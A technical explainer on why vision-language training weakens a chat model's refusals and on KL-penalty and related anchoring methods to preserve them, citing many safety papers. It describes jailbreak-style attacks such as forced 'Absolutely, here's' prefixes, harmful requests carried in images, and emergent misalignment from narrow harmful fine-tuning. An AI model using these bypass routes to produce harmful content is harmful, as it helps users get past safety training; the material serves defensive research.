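# Keeping a vision-language model close to its aligned text model: KL penalties, self-distillation and weight penalties

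## How a chat model is given vision, and how that weakens its refusals

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. Developers usually build one from an existing chat model, which already writes fluently and follows instructions, by continuing its training until it can use the output of an image encoder. That chat model has usually gone through safety training, in which example answers and feedback from human raters are used to teach it to refuse requests for help with things like malware or counterfeiting.

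Vision-language training, which teaches the model to answer questions about images, weakens these refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The new model answers some harmful text requests that the chat model refused, and it often answers harmful requests made partly through images. Anchoring means using any training term or data that limits this damage by keeping the new model close to the original chat model. The new model is compared with a frozen copy of the chat model, called the reference model.

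### Encoder, projector and chat model

Developers usually give a chat model vision by adding an image encoder and a projector. The encoder, in many open models a version of OpenAI's CLIP, cuts the picture into patches and computes a feature vector for each. The projector, often a two-layer neural network, converts each feature vector into the kind of vector the chat model uses for tokens, the words and word pieces that make up its text. The chat model then processes the image vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence, in the same layers. The picture often takes up more of that sequence than the question. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 1,280 image positions in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 256 in Gemma-3-12B.

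Developers normally start by training only the projector. They use captioned pictures and adjust the projector so that the chat model gives the right caption a higher probability. The encoder and the chat model stay frozen, so at the end of this stage the chat model's weights are still identical to the reference model's.

Visual instruction tuning follows. Its data are triples of image, instruction and answer, and now the chat model's own weights change along with the projector's. Recipes differ about the encoder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, kept it frozen, following the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 on which much of the safety research relies. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe a version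 that trains the encoder too. They write the quantities that the two stages minimise as:

- projector training: −log P(caption | image)
- visual instruction tuning: −log P(answer | instruction, image)

The whole process took Lee and colleagues about six hours on four H100 processors, using a chat model with 7 billion parameters and a single pass over the data.

Some developers do not update all of the chat model's weights in visual instruction tuning. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

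W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. There is only poor evidence on whether such a small correction also does less harm to refusals, as the comparison of LLaVA models below shows.

### Measuring the distance from the original model

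A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are its next-token distribution. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the training answer, averaged over the answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training on an answer about a photograph of a bus can also change how the model responds to a request for malware, but the loss doesn't measure that change because it is computed only from the answer about the bus.

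The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one next-token distribution lies from another. Write p for the reference model's distribution and q for the trained model's, at the same point in the same text. Then

- forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]
- reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Both are zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that a user has made a harmful request and that the vocabulary has only three tokens with which the reply can begin.

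| First token of the reply | Reference model, p | Trained model, q |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.6) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.1) = 0.83, and the reverse KL is 1.23. If the reference model refuses more strongly, with 0.949 on "Sorry" and only 0.001 on "Sure", the forward KL rises to 1.05 and the reverse KL to 3.56. Forward KL averages over the reference model's distribution, so it is large when the trained model gives very little probability to tokens that the reference model would probably have written. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's distribution, so it is large when the trained model gives high probability to tokens that the reference model would almost never have written.

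Training with cross-entropy against the reference model's full distribution p, instead of a single correct token, is equivalent to minimising forward KL. This is because the cross-entropy equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which does not depend on the trained model's distribution q.

There are three kinds of anchoring. An output penalty adds the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a penalty weight λ (lambda), to the task loss. Self-distillation trains the new model on responses or token probabilities produced by the original model or a differently prompted copy of it. A weight-space penalty adds a term that grows with the distance between the new and original weights, regardless of the outputs.

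Two further measures concern safety. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test for it is XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Both measures depend on how the answers are judged. Some researchers use a classifier, some search for stock refusal phrases and some read every response, so ASRs from different papers are hard to compare, and comparisons within a paper are more reliable.

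### How much refusal the training removes

Lee and colleagues made the most direct before-and-after comparison. They took LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training, and put it through both stages with the LLaVA data. To rule out harmful training data as the cause, they first removed any questions and answers flagged by Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful text, and any images flagged by a detector for explicit content. They later used Llama Guard 3 to judge the model's answers too.

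| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on SorryBench, harmful text requests | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| ASR on WildJailbreak, a text test built around jailbreak wordings | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| ASR on text, average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| ASR on harmful image prompts, average | no image input | 96.2% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy on seven language benchmarks, average | 51.4% | 51.4% |

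On text, the average ASR rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. These averages are very close to the WildJailbreak figures, so they mostly reflect requests worded to get past a refusal. The model did less badly on SorryBench, though its ASR there still quadrupled. The 96.2% ASR on image prompts has no earlier value for comparison because the chat model could not take images. That figure reflects both refusals the model lost and a kind of caution it was never taught.

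The fall in XSTest refusals from 68% to 19.6% would be welcome on its own, since LLaMA-2 Chat was notorious for refusing too much. The size of the fall is doubtful, however, because *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found that the same chat model accepted 68.4% of the safe XSTest questions, which leaves a refusal rate of about 32%. When Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with Vicuna 7B, another chat model, the text ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while XSTest refusals fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. A model can thus lose much of its resistance to harmful requests while still refusing harmless ones about as often, so over-refusal is not a reliable measure of how much safety has been lost.

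Zong and colleagues gave the same text, without images, to vision-language models and to the chat models they were built on, so any difference had to come from the changed weights. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.5% for Vicuna 7B and 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, the ASR rose only from 3.3% to 6.5%. At 13 billion parameters, the blunt instructions again made little difference (0.4% against 2.1%), but when the researchers told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", the ASR rose from 49.8% to 74.2%. Vision-language training therefore preserves much of the model's response to blunt requests and weakens refusals most when the prompt already makes refusing harder. Lee and colleagues found a consistent gap between SorryBench and WildJailbreak.

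Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning did not make the model safer. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 31.0% on the unsafe XSTest questions and 10.6% on AdvBench, against 26.5% and 6.5% with full fine-tuning on the same data. Zong and colleagues suspected that LoRA learned more readily from the few harmful items in the data. After they removed those items, the two versions of the 7B model were about equally safe.

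Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three vision-language models with their text backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, both alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts, and gave the vision-language models either a relevant picture or a blank one. The researchers labelled all 1,800 responses themselves. In every pair, the vision-language model produced harmful content more often. For LLaVA, the gap was 27.5 percentage points with jailbreak prompts and 6 points without. On 40 questions, 6 points is only two or three answers, so only the jailbreak result is strong evidence. The vision-language models always received an image, so this design cannot separate the effect of the changed weights from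 the effect of the picture.

### Newer models

All of these results concern models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models hold up much better when the harmful request is in the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models, among them Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, with 472 harmful requests under eight image conditions. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests in every condition. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% without an image, 98.5% with a blank one and 98.1% with a harmful one, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image than without. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did get worse, from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. The claim that any image weakens refusals was fair for LLaVA but does not describe these models.

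Refusal rates vary more between models when the harm is only in the picture. Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, and refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Every model refused more often when the image contained the harmful request as written words, with rates between 61.7% and 100%. The models evidently read the words and treated them much like typed text.

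Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, compared how often models refuse harmful prompts written as text alone and as a combination of text and image. They used 972 prompts in both versions and had two other models confirm that nearly all pairs expressed the same intent. The refusal rate fell from 82.0% for text alone to 49.8% for text with an image in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 76.2% to 49.3% in Llama 3.2 Vision. It also fell in commercial models, from 83.0% to 57.0% in GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% in Gemini-3-Flash.

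Neither team tested the text-only models these systems were built from, so their results show how a finished model treats different inputs, not what vision-language training removed. Released models have often had more training after they learned to handle images, so a high refusal rate may reflect later training that restored refusals as much as small initial damage. The before-and-after experiments use older chat models, but they are still closer to the situation of someone about to train a chat model on images without that later repair.

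### Why the refusals weaken

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that forgetting was the most plausible cause. Vision-language data rarely pair a harmful request with a good refusal, so training changes the model's weights without reinforcing refusals. Harmful items in the data are a competing explanation, and they do contribute. Zong and colleagues found 247 unsafe items in the LLaVA data and retrained the models without them. The ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the unsafe XSTest questions dropped from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than double Vicuna's 9.5%. Together with Lee and colleagues' results on filtered data, this makes it unlikely that harmful items cause most of the damage.

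To see how vision training had damaged the model internally, Lee and colleagues put harmful questions to LLaMA-2 Chat and to its vision-trained version and compared the hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each layer. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers. It fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had tied to recognising and refusing malicious requests, and to about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

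Taken alone, that is weak evidence, since the layers that changed most were not the ones tied to refusals. Freezing layers during training gives better evidence. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the text ASR from 58.6% to 41.3% (the baseline here differs a little from the 54.4% above), whereas freezing layers 0 to 5 or 15 to 31 did not lower it. Change in the middle layers therefore causes part of the damage, but not all of it, because 41.3% is still about four times the ASR of the original chat model, and in the repetition with Vicuna the same freezing lowered the ASR less, from 58.7% to 47.6%.

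Refusals might be so easy to disturb because they depend on few neurons. Li and colleagues searched each of their ten models for individual neurons that drive the refusal of harmful text. They found 88 on average, less than 0.01% of the total, and fixing them at the values they normally take for safe requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. Changes to so few neurons could plausibly weaken refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. But Li and colleagues did not compare models before and after vision-language training, so their results do not show that the training damages these neurons.

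A separate line of work attributes the weakened refusals to the image vectors themselves. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful questions that make sense without their pictures. The share of unsafe answers was 61.5% with the pictures, 56.9% with blank images, and 1.9% with the question alone. The weights were identical in all three cases, so changed weights cannot by themselves explain the difference. Liu and colleagues proposed that an image moves the hidden states out of the region in which the chat model learned to refuse. When they computed the typical shift and subtracted it while the model was running, unsafe answers fell to between 3% and 5%. The "text backbone" in their paper is the vision-trained model without an image, so their comparison measures the effect of adding a picture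 but not what training had already removed.

Yang and colleagues found that, across a handful of older models, the gap between image and text representations correlated with the rate of unsafe answers, at 0.71 when measured after visual instruction tuning and 0.78 when measured after projector training. With so few models, these correlations could easily be due to chance. Their intervention is more persuasive. Adding a loss term that pulled image vectors towards text vectors during projector training reduced unsafe answers by up to 16.3% in LLaVA. The gap is already there at the end of projector training, before the chat model's weights have changed, so keeping those weights close to the original cannot remove it. This fits the freezing test by Lee and colleagues, in which fixing the middle layers lowered the attack success rate by 17 points on text prompts but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on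 image prompts.

The best causal evidence on newer models comes from Zhang and colleagues. They used only text prompts to compute the direction in which a model's hidden states differ between safe requests and requests it refuses. When they shifted the hidden states along that direction for 50 harmless image prompts per model, the four models refused 68% to 92% of them. Shifts of the same size in the opposite direction or at right angles produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. Most harmful image prompts fell short of the point where refusal begins. In Qwen2.5-VL, only 42.6% of harmful image prompts lay beyond that point, compared with 91.6% of harmful text prompts.

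Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism survives and that images bypass it. Their experiment shows that refusal can still be triggered when an image is present, but it can't rule out that some of the mechanism was lost, because they never measured the chat models as they were before training. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that in Qwen2-VL, signs of danger in the image grow weaker from layer to layer while the text backbone retains the knowledge needed to refuse.

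Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced where such a signal disappears in a somewhat different task. They built 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other, and asked three models whether an everyday request was safe given the picture. The models wrongly judged an unsafe picture safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases, they still answered correctly when asked directly about the detail, such as whether the light was red. The researchers copied hidden states from one run into another and found that the information about the hazard was present at the image positions but did not reach the text that follows the image. Strengthening the attention between the image positions and that text recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The models were making yes-or-no judgements about situations in which nobody had asked for anything harmful,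 so the result applies to refusals only by analogy.

The explanations are compatible because they account for different failures. Changed weights explain why a vision-trained model answers harmful text prompts even without an image, though the evidence that the middle layers are responsible is decent but incomplete. The shift in representations explains why the same model refuses a typed request but complies when the request includes an image, and interventions from several groups support this explanation. Anchoring on text prompts addresses the first failure, but any effect on prompts with images has to be shown separately.

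### Stable language scores do not show stable safety

A developer who checks only language benchmarks can miss that a model's refusals have weakened. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the average over seven language benchmarks was 51.4% both before and after training, but the text ASR rose fivefold. Among the individual benchmarks, the largest change was a rise of about three points in trivia, and mathematics fell by one and a half. Zong and colleagues' data contain a similar case in MiniGPT-v2, which its developers built on LLaMA-2 Chat with LoRA. It scored only 1.1 points lower than the chat model on language helpfulness, but its ASR on AdvBench was 19.0%, compared with 0% for the chat model.

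Language ability sometimes drops too. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on a knowledge test and a test of open-ended answers fell by 6.5 points. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, compared the language part of five more recent vision-language models with text-only reference models. The vision-language models scored between 1.8 and 9.6 points lower on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a required length or phrase. Their scores on knowledge tasks held up much better. Qwen2.5-VL had the 9.6-point gap on IFEval, but a text-only model that had also received further training showed no drop, which suggests that the images were responsible more than the additional training itself.

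Five of the seven benchmarks in Lee and colleagues' average test general knowledge, common sense or the understanding of sentences in several languages, which vision-language training tends to preserve. The average can therefore stay the same while the model follows instructions less well and refuses far less often. Choi and colleagues did not test safety, so it is not known whether a model that loses accuracy on IFEval also refuses less. Until someone measures both on the same runs, evidence that an anchoring method protects language scores is not evidence that it protects refusals.

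## Penalising changes in the model's outputs with a KL term

The most direct way to anchor a model is to add a term to the training loss that grows as its next-token distributions move away from those of the original chat model. With forward KL, the loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · (1/N) Σₜ KL(pₜ‖qₜ)

Here θ is the set of weights being trained, and L_task is the cross-entropy on answers about images. The sum runs over N token positions in a set of text responses, where pₜ is the reference model's distribution and qₜ is the trained model's. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary visual instruction tuning. Most of the evidence on whether the penalty protects refusals comes from fine-tuning text-only models.

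### One training step

Each training step uses one batch of image, question and answer triples and one batch of text prompts with responses. The model being trained processes the images and questions, and the training code computes the task loss, which is the cross-entropy on the answers. The text batch goes through both this model and the frozen reference model. Both receive the same prompt and preceding response tokens, so any difference between their distributions comes from the weights. The code computes the KL divergence at each response token, averages the values, multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to the task loss.

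A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the trained model's logit for a token x is

q(x) − p(x)

Gradient descent therefore raises the logits of tokens that are less likely than in the reference model and lowers the logits of those that are more likely. Cross-entropy has the same derivative, with p(x) set to 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Backpropagation carries both gradients to the trained weights, while the reference model stays fixed.

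The two models are identical at the first step, so the KL term and its gradient are zero until the weights change. The penalty also doesn't constrain the image vectors that the projector produces, because text prompts don't pass through the projector.

### A refusal token in numbers

In the earlier example, the reference model begins its reply to the harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.90, and with "Sure" or "The" with probability 0.05 each. If training on the image data lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 1.79 and raises that of "Sure" by the same amount, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.30 and that of "Sure" rises to 0.60. The task loss does not reflect this change.

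The forward KL at this position is now 0.83. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.083 to the loss. If the same change in the weights raises the probability of the correct word in an answer about a bus from 0.50 to 0.55, the task loss falls by 0.095, so the total loss still falls. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.83 and the total loss rises. This comparison treats each loss as if it came from a single token. The code actually averages over many tokens, and if the model's prediction has changed only at the first of 50 response tokens, the average KL is 0.017.

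The probability of refusal falls further when the image data produce a larger gradient against it. Suppose this gradient is a constant 0.1, which lowers the logit of "Sorry" and raises that of "Sure". The probabilities settle where λ times the gap between p and q equals 0.1.

| λ | Final probability of "Sorry" | Final probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | towards 0 | towards 1 |
| 0.1 | towards 0 | towards 1 |
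| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

With λ = 0.1, the penalty slows the loss of the refusal but never stops it, because the gap for "Sorry" cannot exceed 0.90 and so the penalty's pull cannot exceed 0.09. The pressure in a real run varies from step to step, but a weak penalty can fail completely over a long training run for the same reason.

### Forward or reverse KL

The two directions differ most when the trained model has moved far from the reference. The derivative of reverse KL with respect to a logit is

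q(x) · [log(q(x)/p(x)) − KL(q‖p)]

The factor q(x) makes the reverse KL gradient small for any token that the trained model has almost stopped using. Suppose the model in the example now gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 and "Sure" 0.98. Forward KL pushes the logit of "Sorry" up with a gradient of 0.89, compared with 0.07 for reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore much better at restoring a refusal that training has nearly erased.

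Reverse KL gives a larger penalty than forward KL when the trained model puts some probability on a token that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model assigns probability 0.949 to "Sorry" and 0.001 to "Sure", and the trained model assigns them 0.85 and 0.10, forward KL is 0.10 and reverse KL is 0.37. The gradient that pushes "Sure" back down is about four times as large under reverse KL. Even a 0.10 probability of "Sure" matters for safety, because a user who can repeat a request needs only one reply that begins with it.

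*SafeSteer* (2026), a method for safety training on a model's own responses, uses reverse KL because it drives the model towards a single, explicit way of refusing. That is reasonable for harmful requests, where one good refusal is enough. But ordinary questions have many good answers, and reverse KL penalises a model relatively little for dropping some of them. Forward KL is therefore the safer default for a penalty that covers general text as well as refusals. The two text-only experiments below that specify a direction also use forward KL.

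### Which text prompts carry the penalty

The KL penalty directly measures changes in the model's outputs only on the prompts used to compute it. A developer can take these prompts from the task data, ordinary conversations, harmful requests or a mixture.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) computed the penalty on the task data. Emergent misalignment is when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. They then repeatedly asked it 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. The table shows the share of misaligned replies without the penalty and with λ = 0.1.

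| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on general questions, and a version with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The last two columns show how much of the fine-tuning task the model learned. The penalty made the model learn less of this harmful task, and it would hold back a useful task in the same way.

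To test how the penalty affects learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on harmless arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, no better than before training. But on questions about Faroese texts, which the untrained model could not answer in the required form, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to hurt most when the task contradicts something the reference model is confident about. Learning to describe pictures is probably closer to the Faroese case, although training on short answers in a fixed format could conflict with the way a chat model usually responds.

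The arithmetic result is more severe than the loss formula suggests. When forward KL and cross-entropy apply to the same token, the best distribution the model can reach is

q = (correct token + λp) / (1 + λ)

where "correct token" stands for a distribution that puts all its probability on that token. With λ = 0.1, the correct token could still reach 0.91 even if the reference model gave it no probability at all. A KL term summed over the whole answer instead of averaged would hold the model back much harder, as would reverse KL against a very confident reference. The notation in the paper leaves the direction open. A λ from one implementation may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another.

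Developers of vision-language models can't copy this design directly, because their task data contain images and the reference model accepts only text. Giving the reference model a substitute for the image is a separate problem. Developers can avoid the difficulty by computing the penalty on separate text prompts.

Ordinary conversations are the easiest prompts to collect, and computing the penalty on them protects general style and instruction following. But they contain few requests that the reference model would refuse. The penalty would stay low if the model matched the reference closely on recipes and travel advice, even if its reply to a request for malware had changed.

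Harmful requests cover exactly those places. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, computed forward KL on 100 harmful prompts while fine-tuning text models on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. To imitate an attack, they replaced 5% to 25% of the task examples with harmful ones. They combined the penalty with gradient surgery, which removes the part of the task gradient that works against the safety gradient. If g_task · g_safe is negative, the method replaces the task gradient with

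g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

and then adds the safety gradient. The new task gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so to a first approximation the task update no longer makes the KL term worse.

With Gemma-3-4B, the ASR averaged 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad, while task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Yi and colleagues also replaced the KL term with cross-entropy on written refusals. With only ten safety examples, the ASR was 31.5% for written refusals and 4.6% for KL, which is good evidence for using KL when safety prompts are scarce. Written refusals needed at least 100 examples to do as well. A written refusal provides only the correct next token at each step, whereas the reference distribution provides a target for every token in the vocabulary.

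Gradient surgery looks less useful for harmless image data. The average cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was −0.16 when all the task data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. With an average near zero, surgery would have little to remove, though the gradients can still conflict at individual steps. Training on harmless data may still weaken safety, because small updates nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient can add up over thousands of steps.

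A sensible prompt set for vision-language training would mix ordinary conversations with harmful requests, including jailbreak wordings. The ASR rose much further on those wordings than on plain harmful requests in the LLaMA-2 experiment by Lee and colleagues. The set would also include harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the penalty preserves the reference model's willingness to answer them.

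The responses that follow the prompts matter as well. If every harmful prompt is paired with the reference model's own refusal, the penalty measures differences between the models only along that refusal, and not in what the trained model would do after beginning with "Sure". Computing KL on responses sampled from the trained model fixes this, but requires generating text during training.

### All tokens or only those that matter for safety

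A refusal may be a hundred tokens long, but much of what makes it a refusal comes at the beginning. Once a reply has begun "Sorry, I can't help with", almost any model will continue it similarly. Averaging the KL over the whole reply can therefore hide a large change at the first token.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens. If a reference model was aligned this way, a developer could give those tokens more weight in the KL penalty. With the paper's own method for training reasoning models, however, the KL between the aligned model and its base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts. A penalty limited to the first few tokens would miss much of what that training changed. Developers can measure the KL at each token position between their own reference model and its base model before deciding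 how to weight the penalty.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restricted the penalty by vocabulary instead of position. Their method, PACT, first lets an aligned chat model answer harmful questions. It then feeds the answers to both the aligned model and the base model from before safety training, and gives each token v in the vocabulary a score:

d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)] over all questions and positions

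The 50 tokens with the highest scores are the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and a comma, so most are ordinary words that are common in refusals. They do influence safety. Adding 5 to their logits in the base model Qwen2.5-7B cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Boosting 50 random tokens barely changed the ASR. A model that says "I cannot" more often will probably also refuse harmless requests more often. The paper measures only task accuracy and ASR, which would not reveal this.

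During fine-tuning, PACT computes forward KL only over the safety tokens and gives more weight to those with higher scores. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 text examples, 10% of them harmful, with λ = 3. They also added its components one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a news classification task.

| Method | Task accuracy | ASR on StrongREJECT | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
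| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Weights for the safety tokens added | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Reference signal without the prompt added | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Weaker correction later in the response | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench by only 4 points, and adding the weights lowered it by another 17.5. The largest improvement, 41 points, came from changing the reference signal. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model predicts the next token after that harmful text, which weakens its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions that the reference model makes without seeing the user's prompt.

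A vision-language developer can avoid the problem which that correction solves by applying the penalty to separate harmful prompts followed by the reference model's own refusals. The reference model then never has to continue a harmful answer. The gain from safety tokens might still carry over, but it is a smaller reason to adopt PACT than its headline results suggest. The penalty over the whole vocabulary didn't reduce task accuracy much here either.

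When the KL is computed over only part of the vocabulary, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can hide a large change. Suppose the reference model gives two safety tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and the trained model gives them 0.06 and 0.03. After rescaling, both pairs become 0.67 and 0.33, so the KL is zero even though the refusal has almost disappeared. Adding a category for the total probability of all other tokens, instead of rescaling, raises the KL to 1.85.

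### Memory and compute

With full fine-tuning, the reference model is a second copy of the chat model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB in 16-bit precision. The copy needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it takes much less memory than the model being trained.

LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary. Since the trained weights are W + BA and W stays frozen, switching off the correction BA restores the original model. The code runs the text batch once with the adapter on and once with it off. This saves the memory a second copy would need, but the extra forward pass still takes time. Kaczér and colleagues used this method and described the added training overhead as negligible. Yi and colleagues used a separate reference model and reported that training took 27.7 GB-hours (memory multiplied by time), compared with 14.4 for their method with written refusals and 7.3 for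 ordinary fine-tuning.

The two models' output distributions can take a lot of memory. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each model's logits for eight responses of 500 tokens take about 2.4 GB in 32-bit precision. Computing the KL a few hundred positions at a time limits the memory used.

If the text responses are fixed, a developer can run the reference model once before training and save its predictions. For 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, the full distributions take 12.8 GB in 16-bit precision. Saving only the 50 most likely tokens at each position, with their identifiers, takes about 60 MB. The code should again put the remaining probability into one extra category. The resulting KL is never larger than the true value, because it ignores differences among the tokens in that category.

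This shortcut suits forward KL, which weights each token by its probability under the reference model. It is a poor fit for reverse KL, which can depend heavily on tokens that the reference model almost never uses and that the saved list therefore omits. It also can't be used with responses sampled from the model being trained, because they don't exist before training.

### Which model serves as the reference

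A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, including its faults. If a developer uses LLaMA-2 Chat as the reference, a successful penalty will preserve its tendency to refuse harmless questions. If the reference model has already lost some of its refusals of harmful requests, the penalty tends to prevent further training from restoring them.

This can happen by accident. Switching off the adapter recovers the original chat model only if the developer attached the adapter to that model. This still works if the adapter is added after projector training, because that stage doesn't change the chat model's weights. But if the developer adds the adapter to a finished model such as LLaVA-1.5, switching it off gives LLaVA-1.5, with its weakened refusals, instead of Vicuna, the original chat model.

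Preference training usually makes the same choice by default. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), with the loss

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] )

where π is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability and σ is the logistic function. The formula comes from maximising a reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference model, so β plays a role similar to λ. The reference is normally the model as it was when preference training began.

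Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, used DPO to repair the language ability of LLaVA-1.5-13B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended text questions out of ten, Vicuna 13B scored 6.57 and LLaVA only 5.99, even though LLaVA's training data included 40,000 text conversations. LLaVA wrote four answers to each of about 5,000 questions about images, and Google's Gemini Pro scored them. In each preference pair, the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one and the rejected answer scored at least two points lower. After DPO with β = 0.1, LLaVA scored 6.73 on MT-Bench, slightly above Vicuna.

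The reference model was LLaVA-1.5-13B itself, and Vicuna had no part in the training. Keeping the model close to this reference can only have limited how far it moved from its weakened state, so the improvement must have come from the preference data or from some other effect of the training. More training on image questions was not enough, since supervised fine-tuning on answers written by Gemini lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.01.

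One check by Li, Lin and Pei raises doubts about how much the preferences contributed. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn, and the score was still 6.26. Over a third of the gain may therefore have another cause or be noise, since each score comes from a single run over 160 answers. The experiment didn't measure refusals, so the higher score doesn't show that they recovered.

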